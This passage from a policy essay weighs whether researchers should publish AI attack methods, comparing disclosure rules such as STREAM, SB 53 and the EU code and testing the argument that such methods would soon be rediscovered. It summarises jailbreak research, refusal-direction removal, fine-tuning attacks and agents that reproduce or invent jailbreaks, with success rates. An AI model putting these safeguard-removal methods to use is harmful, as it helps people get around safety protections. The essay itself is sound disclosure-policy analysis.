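There is better evidence that the long deliberation led to a more informative paper. The team had released an early version in December 2024, and Alexanian said they put a lot of information back in before final publication. Even the early version impressed some scientists who were used to warnings about AI and biology backed by little data.

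The insiders have continued to cooperate. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi's *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* describes a consortium, founded in 2024, whose members have responded jointly to this weakness and at least one other. The consortium has written data-sharing agreements modeled on those in computer security and is setting up a permanent working group. IBBIS has also discussed similar access rules with other holders of sensitive results. This suggests people in the field find the approach useful, though companies that already work together are much easier to vet than strangers.

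The protein study was an unusually favorable case for restricting access. A fix existed, and a few dozen companies could install it. The team alerted manufacturers through a trade body with just over 40 members in ten countries. Evaluators of an open-weight model have no comparable group to warn. Much of the danger in the protein study also lay in files that take work to produce, and a committee can control who receives them.

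### What STREAM asks evaluators to report

The STREAM reporting standard for chemical and biological tests applies a similar idea to AI models. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and arrived at 28 criteria. A report gets one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting it partly, and nothing otherwise.

Three of the criteria concern elicitation. A report should identify the exact version of the model, list the safeguards that were active during the test, and describe the elicitation techniques for the test "in sufficient detail."

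McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to give sensitive details to an independent party instead of publishing them, either because of security risks or to protect proprietary methods. The developer loses no points for this, but the independent party has to provide a statement about what it received.

STREAM grades only how well a developer reports its tests, so a company could earn full marks for describing weak elicitation. That is sensible when the description is public, because readers can see that the elicitation was weak. When the details go to a third party, readers depend on what that party is willing to say. They would learn very little from a statement that an institute had received a document. METR's review of the gpt-oss training was more useful because METR published its recommendations and what OpenAI did about them.

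STREAM is a voluntary standard whose first version dates from August 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks three company reports from the previous spring against it. The paper notes that several developers already gave many details of their tests to selected outside organizations, so the standard partly formalizes an existing practice.

### The companies' own proposal

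The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, has proposed a more cautious scheme. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information by whether companies should publish it, share it with trusted experts, or keep it almost entirely private.

Elicitation falls mostly into the middle group. The Forum would publish general principles, such as the use of tools, and an estimate of the effort, such as hours spent. Details of scaffolds and fine-tuning would go only to trusted researchers, other developers and government agencies. The data used to improve a model's score on a biology test would stay with the developer and, where appropriate, the government. OpenAI went somewhat further when it described its gpt-oss training data to METR and two other outside reviewers.

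According to a footnote, many of the experts wanted companies to publish the details of elicitation, but there wasn't enough agreement to put them in the public tier. The Forum chose to share information more widely only when confidence was high that doing so was safe, so unresolved disagreement counted in favor of restriction.

Some experts also argued that a company should publish more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. This makes sense because a method that failed to produce anything dangerous is less useful to an attacker, though it might still work on a more capable model. If the test does find a dangerous capability, researchers might publish little beyond the overall risk level. But if they followed this policy consistently, readers could guess from a sparse report that the model had crossed a threshold.

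Government institutes have leaned toward openness without settling the details. In its published guidance, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks evaluators to state what elicitation they carried out in each test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's ISED, recommends documenting the methods, datasets and test procedures. But in February 2026, MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* reported that the institutes still had to discuss what information evaluators should share.

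### The EU code and California's SB 53

Two sets of legal rules now affect what the largest developers disclose. The EU's AI Act places obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and a company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework describing how they manage those risks.

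The code's safety chapter, which the European Commission published in July 2025, also requires a report on each model. The chapter calls for tests that use state-of-the-art elicitation and match what a relevant attacker could achieve. Companies send the report to the AI Office and publish at most a summary, only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove material from the summary that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying obligations since August 2026.

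California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and relies more on publication. Large developers must publish their frameworks and, when they release a new model, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A company that redacts must describe the type of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the full text for five years.

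SB 53 has no separate rule for elicitation methods. A company could summarize its tests without describing those methods, and then it would have nothing to redact. The law also doesn't require an outsider to read the redacted passages before the company releases the model. The requirement to keep the unredacted information for five years mainly helps investigators who later want to find out what the company knew.

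| Rule | What the public gets | Who else sees the details |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM (voluntary) | A description of the elicitation, without sensitive parts | An independent party, which provides a statement |
| Frontier Model Forum (voluntary) | The amount of effort and general principles | Trusted experts, but not the training data |
| EU code (voluntary route to meeting a legal duty) | A summary, where necessary | The AI Office |
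| SB 53 (law) | A framework and summaries, with redactions explained | Nobody automatically; the company keeps the full text |

All four sets of rules let companies withhold information for commercial reasons as well as for safety. Both reasons often apply to a good elicitation method, because the techniques that raise a score on a test of dangerous capabilities can also improve a product. A company might therefore call a detail hazardous when it mostly wants to keep it from competitors, and an ordinary reader couldn't tell. SB 53 addresses this most directly by making the company give a reason for withholding information. STREAM's independent party could do better if it were willing to say that a redaction looked unnecessary.

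### Too much detail or too little

Some experts think evaluators disclose too much, and others think they disclose too little. The 2025 edition of the *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues) warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share". It drew on comments from more than 100 participants at a conference that April, including staff from leading AI companies and government institutes, so the concern isn't limited to companies protecting their secrets.

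The same document generally favors sharing. It lists risk evaluations among the kinds of information that rivals would benefit from exchanging, as Boeing and Airbus do with safety data. It also suggests that companies may want to share carefully defined risk thresholds widely. OpenAI, by contrast, withheld its biology thresholds for gpt-oss.

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They marked companies down for vagueness about elicitation. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for the section on analyzing and evaluating risk was 17%. Even a company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have scored only 39% on that section, the lowest such maximum in the study.

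These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises. They also apply demanding standards to a young industry. But the complaint about vague language is fair, because many frameworks say that a company "may consider" a step or will take it "as appropriate", which makes it almost impossible to show that the company broke a commitment.

The two criticisms conflict less than they appear to, because a company's framework can commit it to precise future tests without publishing the full method. The company could commit to testing a version of each model that doesn't refuse requests, to fine-tuning that version on the dangerous subject, and to spending at least as much as a specified attacker could afford. A regulator could then check whether the company had kept these commitments, and an attacker would learn little from reading them.

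California's law may discourage companies from being so precise, because it penalizes them for breaking commitments they word themselves. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promises 1,000 hours of elicitation and does only 900, it has clearly fallen short, but a shortfall is harder to identify if it promised only "appropriate" effort.

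### Who gets left out

Vetting tends to favor people with a recognized employer. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes that research institutions vouch for the users of biological design tools, which is practical because universities and laboratories already know who works for them. This would be harder in AI safety research, where much of the useful criticism comes from people working alone or in small groups. For example, the reader who noticed that one of AISLE's models also reported a flaw in corrected code didn't need anyone's permission to run the test. IBBIS lets unaffiliated applicants explain themselves, but some probably wouldn't bother.

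Even critics who get access may be unable to support their conclusions in public. If Chris Rohlf had received the Illinois team's prompts under a nondisclosure agreement, he could have tested his doubts about the GPT-4 agent properly but might not have been able to show readers the evidence. An access agreement should therefore at least let a vetted reader publish a verdict, including a negative one, without the authors' permission. METR did not have that freedom when it reviewed the gpt-oss training.

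Cost is another obstacle. Microsoft could afford a permanent endowment, but a few students with a surprising result can't pay for a committee that will keep working after they graduate. A shared repository would spread the expense, and IBBIS might become one for biology. AI evaluators would need an equivalent with expertise in model training and hacking, and somebody would have to decide who runs it. A government institute is the obvious candidate, though a researcher in another country might reasonably hesitate to give it a new way of making models more dangerous.

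### Leaks, and methods that fit in one sentence

An approved reader can leak a file, lose it to a thief, or have bad intentions that the committee missed. A nondisclosure agreement gives honest people a reason to be careful but can't undo a leak. Each approval adds risk, so a program becomes less secure as it reaches more researchers.

Companies have more control over a restricted tool than over a restricted document. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers based on risk and notes that managed access also allows oversight of how people use a tool. Evaluators could apply this to elicitation by letting approved researchers run the code on a monitored computer without downloading it. The researchers could test a claim about a training method, look at the results and try changes, while the data stayed where it was. This would cost more and would frustrate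 anyone who wanted to combine the code with their own.

Researchers can sometimes avoid the difficulty by working with safer material. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues followed up the Microsoft study using harmless stand-ins for dangerous proteins in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. An AI evaluator could demonstrate a training method on a harmless subject, publish that version in full, and restrict only the data for the dangerous one. Other researchers could then check that the method works, but an attacker could also use it by supplying dangerous data.

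Restricting access to a method does little once it is public. The biosecurity expert Jaime Yassif supports restricting access to high-risk biological data but thinks it would probably be futile to try to remove data already in circulation. A team that wants to give its method only to vetted readers therefore has to decide this before it posts a first draft. The Microsoft group did so, and its early version contained less than the final paper. AI researchers, by contrast, usually post a full preprint within weeks of finishing the work.

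Some methods are also too simple to restrict this way. A committee could have held the prompts that Kaunismaa and colleagues used to collect training data from a guarded model, and let honest researchers apply for them. But the team had to publish the main idea, that training on harmless answers can improve a model at harmful tasks, to warn anybody. Vetted access would have been even less effective for the refusal-direction paper. Restricting the code would have slowed down people who couldn't write their own, but a skilled reader could have reproduced the method from the finding alone.

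## Does the argument that these methods are generic and soon rediscovered hold?

If a skilled reader can rebuild a method from a one-sentence finding, withholding the rest may look pointless. Many of the researchers in these cases made a similar argument when they published. Arditi and colleagues noted that fine-tuning could already remove refusals. FAR.AI's researchers thought motivated attackers would probably find their fine-tuning attack without help. Rohlf assumed that criminals already had agents like the Illinois team's.

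This is the rediscovery argument, and it usually takes up a sentence or two of an ethics statement. It combines three claims:

1. The method is already known in outline.
2. Anyone who matters could reinvent it cheaply.
3. Publishing it does not enlarge the group of people who use it.

A method can be easy for an expert to reinvent even though thousands of other people would use it only if someone published it. Evidence that these methods are generic and soon rediscovered therefore doesn't show that publishing them gives attackers little help, though researchers tend to assume it does.

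### The case against obscurity

Computer security researchers have distrusted secrecy for half a century. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out principles for designing systems that protect information. One of them, open design, begins "The design should not be secret." A system should stay safe even when attackers know how it works, because its safety should depend on something small and easier to guard, such as a password. Outsiders can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and a skeptical user can check that it works. (Shostack + Friends Blog's *Friday Star Wars* (2005) quotes the principle in full.)

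The principle is advice for people who build protections. Applied to AI, it means a developer should assume users may know how to remove a model's refusals. That is a good reason to publish that refusals can be removed cheaply, but it doesn't follow that anyone should publish the steps.

Open design also assumes that something, such as a password, stays secret. The developer of a closed model can keep the weights from users, but an open-weight model has no equivalent secret, because its refusals are part of the file that everyone downloads. By Saltzer and Schroeder's standard, those refusals were never much of a protection. Keeping quiet about how to remove them doesn't change that, though it may delay some people.

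### "Any dedicated team"

In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues) presented an automated way to find strings of text that get a model to answer harmful requests. The method worked on 99 of 100 requests to one small open model. The strings also worked on closed models that the team could not inspect, succeeding up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% of the time on Claude. The team published the full method and its code after sharing preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic.

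Zou and colleagues defended publishing their methods by saying the techniques were simple, had appeared in similar forms before, and "ultimately would be discoverable by any dedicated team". They added that hand-written prompts for the same purpose were already circulating, so the extra harm was small for now. They expected the risk to grow as models began to act on their own.

Another passage in their paper makes the claim about dedicated teams look less certain. Zou and colleagues ask why such attacks didn't exist yet, given how simple the method was. People had been trying, and only weeks earlier a group that included two of the same researchers had reported that automated searches could not reliably break chat models. In Zou and colleagues' comparison, their method succeeded 88% of the time and the closest earlier technique 25%, while two others never succeeded. They suspect that earlier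 researchers had concentrated on easier problems, such as fooling programs that classify text.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the word "ultimately". Other people knew all the parts, and somebody would surely have combined them properly eventually, but nobody can say whether that would have taken a month or two years.

The paper's appendix contains better support for publishing. The team wrote its test requests with an open model that somebody else had released and that did not refuse harmful requests. Anyone who wanted harmful text from a language model in July 2023 could have used such a model. This suggests that publishing the new attack added little harm, whether or not others would have found it, because attackers already had a substitute.

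### Why AI research may differ from software security

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examined the same kind of reasoning three years earlier. It responded to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had at first withheld for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics of that decision borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would easily build their own model, that defenders needed the knowledge, and that relying on secrecy never works. Two master's students built a copy of GPT-2 to prove the point.

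Shevlane and Dafoe think these arguments often hold for software flaws. The developer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a software flaw themselves, since that is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

Defenders against AI misuse often have no such remedy. Shevlane and Dafoe mention criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. They exploited the fact that people recognize each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Software that detects fake voices helps only partly, because attackers can train against it and somebody would have to monitor the calls.

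They give a second example from outside computing. In 2003, a researcher from computer security, where publishing such methods was normal, showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He admitted there was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

A closed AI model is like software because its owner can still change it, while a released open-weight model is more like the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe didn't make this distinction, since they wrote before chatbots had refusals that could be removed, but it follows from their reasoning.

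Shevlane and Dafoe also describe a "Goldilocks zone" containing the people who gain the most from a publication, those skilled enough to use it but not to have discovered it themselves. Who falls into that zone depends on what the researchers release. A scientific insight helps experts who had nearly reached it, code helps less skilled people, and a trained model helps those who can't afford the computing. They warn against considering only the most capable attackers, such as governments, when many others have less talent and money.

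Their most disputable advice is to give no weight to the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They would have researchers ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise, every team can justify publishing by saying that the others will.

That is a good question for a conference or a funder writing a policy, but it is less convincing for a single team when the competing work is already out. The earlier papers on Llama 2 would have remained public whatever rule Palisade's researchers followed. Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard existing papers as well as predictions about future ones. This seems too strict, since a published paper is already available, while a prediction can be wrong or self-serving.

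They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused makes people less secure in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They do not weigh this against the other benefits of open science.

### Is the method already known?

The cases mostly support this argument. Palisade's work on Llama 2, OpenAI's on gpt-oss, FAR.AI's toolkit, the Illinois agent, HexStrike-AI and ARTEX all relied on techniques that specialists already knew. The refusal direction was newer, but fine-tuning already achieved the same result. The main exceptions are the 2026 finding about harmless training answers and the weakness in DNA screening.

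However, "in outline" is a low bar. Vidoc and Semgrep got very different results with the same model, which suggests that a lot can depend on the details of a scaffold. Those details can make a recipe valuable even when the idea behind it is widely known.

The argument that these methods are generic and soon rediscovered justifies publishing the general approach, because readers can find that approach elsewhere. Researchers often use the same argument to justify releasing code or data, but then they need to show that the specific details are public or easy to work out.

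### Could anyone who matters reinvent it cheaply?

Refusal removal is easy to reinvent, as Jack Morris showed with the smaller gpt-oss model within two weeks of its release. Other groups were also doing related work when Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction.

The argument is weaker for expensive methods, such as the biology and hacking training that OpenAI gave the larger gpt-oss. For attack frameworks, whether it holds depends on the attacker. The state-backed group of 2025 built its own framework, while the attacker in Zhuhai used a general-purpose agent instead, which failed.

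AI is now making some of this work much faster. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents turn each of 30 papers about getting past models' safeguards into a working program, which took 28 minutes per paper on average. The programs' success rates differed from the published ones by 0.26 percentage points on average, though individual results were up to 20 points higher or 16 points lower. The agents could consult the original researchers' code for 22 of the attacks but had only the papers' text for the other eight.

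A team that publishes every detail of such an attack except the code may therefore delay attackers by less than an hour. The result doesn't extend to papers that withhold the prompts, because the agents copied the prompts from the papers whenever an attack depended on them. It also doesn't show that agents could repeat months of training on a large cluster.

Agents can improve on published attacks too. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that studied more than 30 existing methods and then devised new attacks. Against a safety filter made by OpenAI, the best new attack succeeded on 80% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with less than 50% for the best existing one.

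The same researchers then removed most of the library, leaving the agents with one early method and internet access. Both models they tried did much worse. Claude Opus 4.6's error score rose from 0.12 to 2.12, and GPT-5.5's rose from 1.06 to 6.03. Most of the progress had come from recombining published ideas, and new ideas were rare.

This complicates the claim that someone would soon have found a method anyway. The next attack is so easy to find partly because researchers published the last thirty. Each team can truthfully say its own paper added little, even if the papers together made the work far easier. Shevlane and Dafoe's question about the whole field applies well here, and it will matter more as agents get better at using the literature.

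### Does publishing enlarge the group?

This claim fails in the case with the best evidence, because the automated refusal-removal tool drew in hundreds of new producers. ARTEX probably enlarged the group of attackers too, but the evidence is weaker.

The other cases can't settle whether the argument holds. There is no public evidence that anyone has misused OpenAI's outline, the Illinois paper, FAR.AI's toolkit or the 2026 fine-tuning method, but anyone who did would have little reason to say where the idea came from. Nobody has confirmed a break-in with HexStrike-AI, Palisade did not publish a full recipe for Llama 2, and IBBIS hasn't reported how many people have its restricted material.

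Evidence from ordinary cybercrime also suggests that most attackers don't reinvent things. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) cites research showing that attackers keep using the same exploit, a program or technique that takes advantage of a flaw, for up to two or three years before another replaces it on a large scale. If an old exploit still works on enough computers, there's little reason to develop a new one. Such attackers don't benefit much from a description of a new technique until somebody else turns it into a product.

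### A simple model

A rough formula separates these two groups:

extra misuse = a × d + b × T

Here a is the monthly misuse by skilled actors, and d is the number of months that publication saves them. For people who need a ready-made tool, b is their monthly misuse once they have one, and T is the number of months until someone else would have released one.

Suppose a team releases a method as an easy-to-use program (all numbers here are invented). Skilled actors would cause 40 incidents a month with the method, but they could work it out themselves in one month. Everyone else would cause five incidents a month, but without the release they would have waited a year for another tool. The release then causes 40 × 1 + 5 × 12 = 100 extra incidents, 60 of them by everyone else.

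| What changes | Skilled actors (a × d) | People who need a tool (b × T) | Extra incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 × 1 = 40 | 5 × 12 = 60 | 100 |
| Skilled actors could rediscover the method in a week | 40 × 0.25 = 10 | 5 × 12 = 60 | 70 |
| Someone else would release a tool in two months | 40 × 1 = 40 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 50 |
| The team publishes only a description, and nobody builds a tool from it | 40 × 1 = 40 | 0 | 40 |
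| The team publishes only a description, and somebody builds a tool from it after four months | 40 × 1 = 40 | 5 × 8 = 40 | 80 |

Easy rediscovery makes d small, but it has no bearing on b. Even if skilled actors could work out the method in an afternoon, about 60 extra incidents would remain. Easy rediscovery doesn't necessarily make T small either, because the people who rediscover a method may keep it to themselves or never make it convenient to use. The refusal-direction code was public for about 17 months before the automated tool appeared.

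The tool users' share is larger whenever b ÷ a is greater than d ÷ T. In the example, d ÷ T is one-twelfth, so the two shares are equal when tool users cause only a twelfth as much misuse per month as the experts. An evaluator who thinks only about sophisticated attackers can easily miss how large the tool users' share may be.

Arditi and colleagues didn't release a consumer product, but their paper made it easier for someone else to build one, much as in the last row of the table. In such a case, the only effect of publishing is that the tool arrives some months earlier. It is eight months in the table, but nobody knows the number in real cases.

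The formula counts every incident equally, although one skilled group with a biological weapon could do more damage than thousands of amateurs with a chatbot. For dangers like that, a short head start could matter more than years of minor misuse. The formula also leaves out whatever defenders gain from the publication, and it assumes that misuse continues at a steady rate.

The hardest quantity to estimate is b, because it should include only misuse that people couldn't have managed some other way. If people can already download an unrestricted model that does what they want, a new refusal-removal tool adds nothing to b, however popular it becomes. The availability of such models is a better defense of publishing refusal-removal methods than the rediscovery argument, but it applies less well to ARTEX, because its users had fewer ready-made substitutes.

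### What the 1,120 extra models mean

According to 10a Labs, people posted about 89 original modified models a month before the automated tool came out and about 338 a month in the 4.5 months after it. That is (338 − 89) × 4.5, or about 1,120 more models than if the earlier rate had continued.

That figure doesn't measure the tool's effect, because production may already have been growing and new base models came out in the same months. The tool's share of new originals gives another way to check it. At 338 a month, people posted about 1,520 originals in all. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* reports that the tool accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026 and a similar share in November. If that share held throughout, people made roughly 820 originals with the tool.

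That leaves about 700 models made in some other or unidentified way, when the old rate would have produced only 400 in total, so something besides the tool may have been increasing production. Some of the 820 would probably have existed without the tool, because their makers would have used another technique. But 10a Labs couldn't identify the technique for 21% of all the originals in its study, so the tool's actual share could be higher than 54%.

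Attributing the increase to the 2024 paper takes another assumption, namely that nobody would have built an equally convenient tool without it.

The count of 1,120 models also doesn't measure how much harm was done. A few enthusiasts produce a large share of the total, with 22 accounts making 31% of all the originals that 10a Labs found, and 61% of producers posted only one. The growth in producers, about 415 accounts, is a better measure of whether the group got larger, but making a model without refusals isn't misuse by itself. To estimate b, researchers would need to know how many people did something harmful that they couldn't have done with an older model, which none of these counts measures.

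### What software security researchers found

For ordinary software, researchers have better data on whether publishing helps attackers. Companies run systems that record attempted attacks, so researchers can compare flaws that became public in different ways.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws announced to everyone at once with flaws reported first only to the developer or security companies. Their data came from 2.4 billion alerts at 960 firms, according to their article for LSE. Immediate public disclosure led to earlier attacks on more of the firms. The effect was stronger when many other flaws became public at the same time, perhaps because attackers take advantage of defenders who are already busy.

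But the total number of attacks was about the same under full and limited disclosure. Attacks on fully disclosed flaws started sooner but also ended sooner, which Mitra and Ransbotham take as a sign that defenders reacted faster. They don't conclude that limited disclosure is better. In terms of the formula, publication made the misuse start earlier, and faster repairs made it end earlier.

Their study is about announcing a flaw, which is closer to publishing a result than a method. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* (2021) covers exploit code, meaning programs that demonstrate or carry out an attack. The company had the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, analyze nearly 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020, using data from almost 500 organizations and from attack sensors.

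Attackers exploited only 3.7% of the flaws. About a third of the exploited flaws had public exploit code, and these drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity as the other exploited flaws, across six times as many organizations. When the code came out before the patch, attacks happened 98 days earlier on average than when it came out after.

Kenna Security also found that organizations fixed flaws slightly more slowly when exploit code came out before the patch, contrary to the common defense that early release speeds up repairs. They took an average of 63 days, compared with 53 when the patch came first. Systems for detecting the attacks also took longer to appear. This doesn't necessarily contradict Mitra and Ransbotham, since disclosing a flaw may lead people to fix it sooner even if publishing exploit code doesn't.

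The report says it ruled out every other explanation for the earlier attacks, but it tested only two. An easily exploited flaw in popular software attracts both exploit writers and criminals, so exploit code and attacks would tend to appear together even if the code made no difference. Sensors may also be better at recognizing attacks that use well-known code. Kenna Security sells a product that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, and such products can use public exploit code as a warning sign.

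Comparing the same flaws before and after exploit code came out would avoid some of these problems. An earlier report in the series, Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction*, found that detected attacks rose fivefold when exploit code appeared. But half of all exploits came out within two weeks of the flaw's publication, so the publication of the flaw may have caused some of the increase.

Together, these studies make it likely that publishing attack code increases attacks, even though criminals can often write their own. Most of the flaws they exploited had no public code, but they attacked those flaws much less than the ones that did. It is uncertain how much of the fifteenfold difference comes from the code.

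### Patches and released weights

Mitra and Ransbotham's most reassuring result depends on repairs. Nobody can repair an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so misuse that starts earlier doesn't also end earlier.

Repairs are slow in software as well. Kenna Security found that organizations took about 22 days to fix half of the flaws in their Google and Microsoft products, but around 900 days for Linux and SAP. Unlike an old copy of Llama 2, though, those systems do get safer over time.

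The comparison may also exaggerate the danger of publishing refusal-removal methods. A working exploit can get a criminal directly into a company's network, whereas someone using a model without refusals gets only answers and still has to carry out the crime. It would be a mistake to expect anything similar to Kenna Security's fifteenfold figure here.

The comparison is much closer for attack frameworks. HexStrike-AI and ARTEX target ordinary computer systems, whose owners can install patches or change stolen passwords. But each repair protects one system from one weakness, and the framework can still search for others.

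Open-weight models go out of date, which works a little like a patch. An unrestricted version of Llama 2 is of little interest to someone who can get a much stronger model. A removal method that worked on only one generation of models would go out of date with them, but the refusal-direction technique has kept working across several generations, including on Gemma 4, which Google released nearly two years after the paper.
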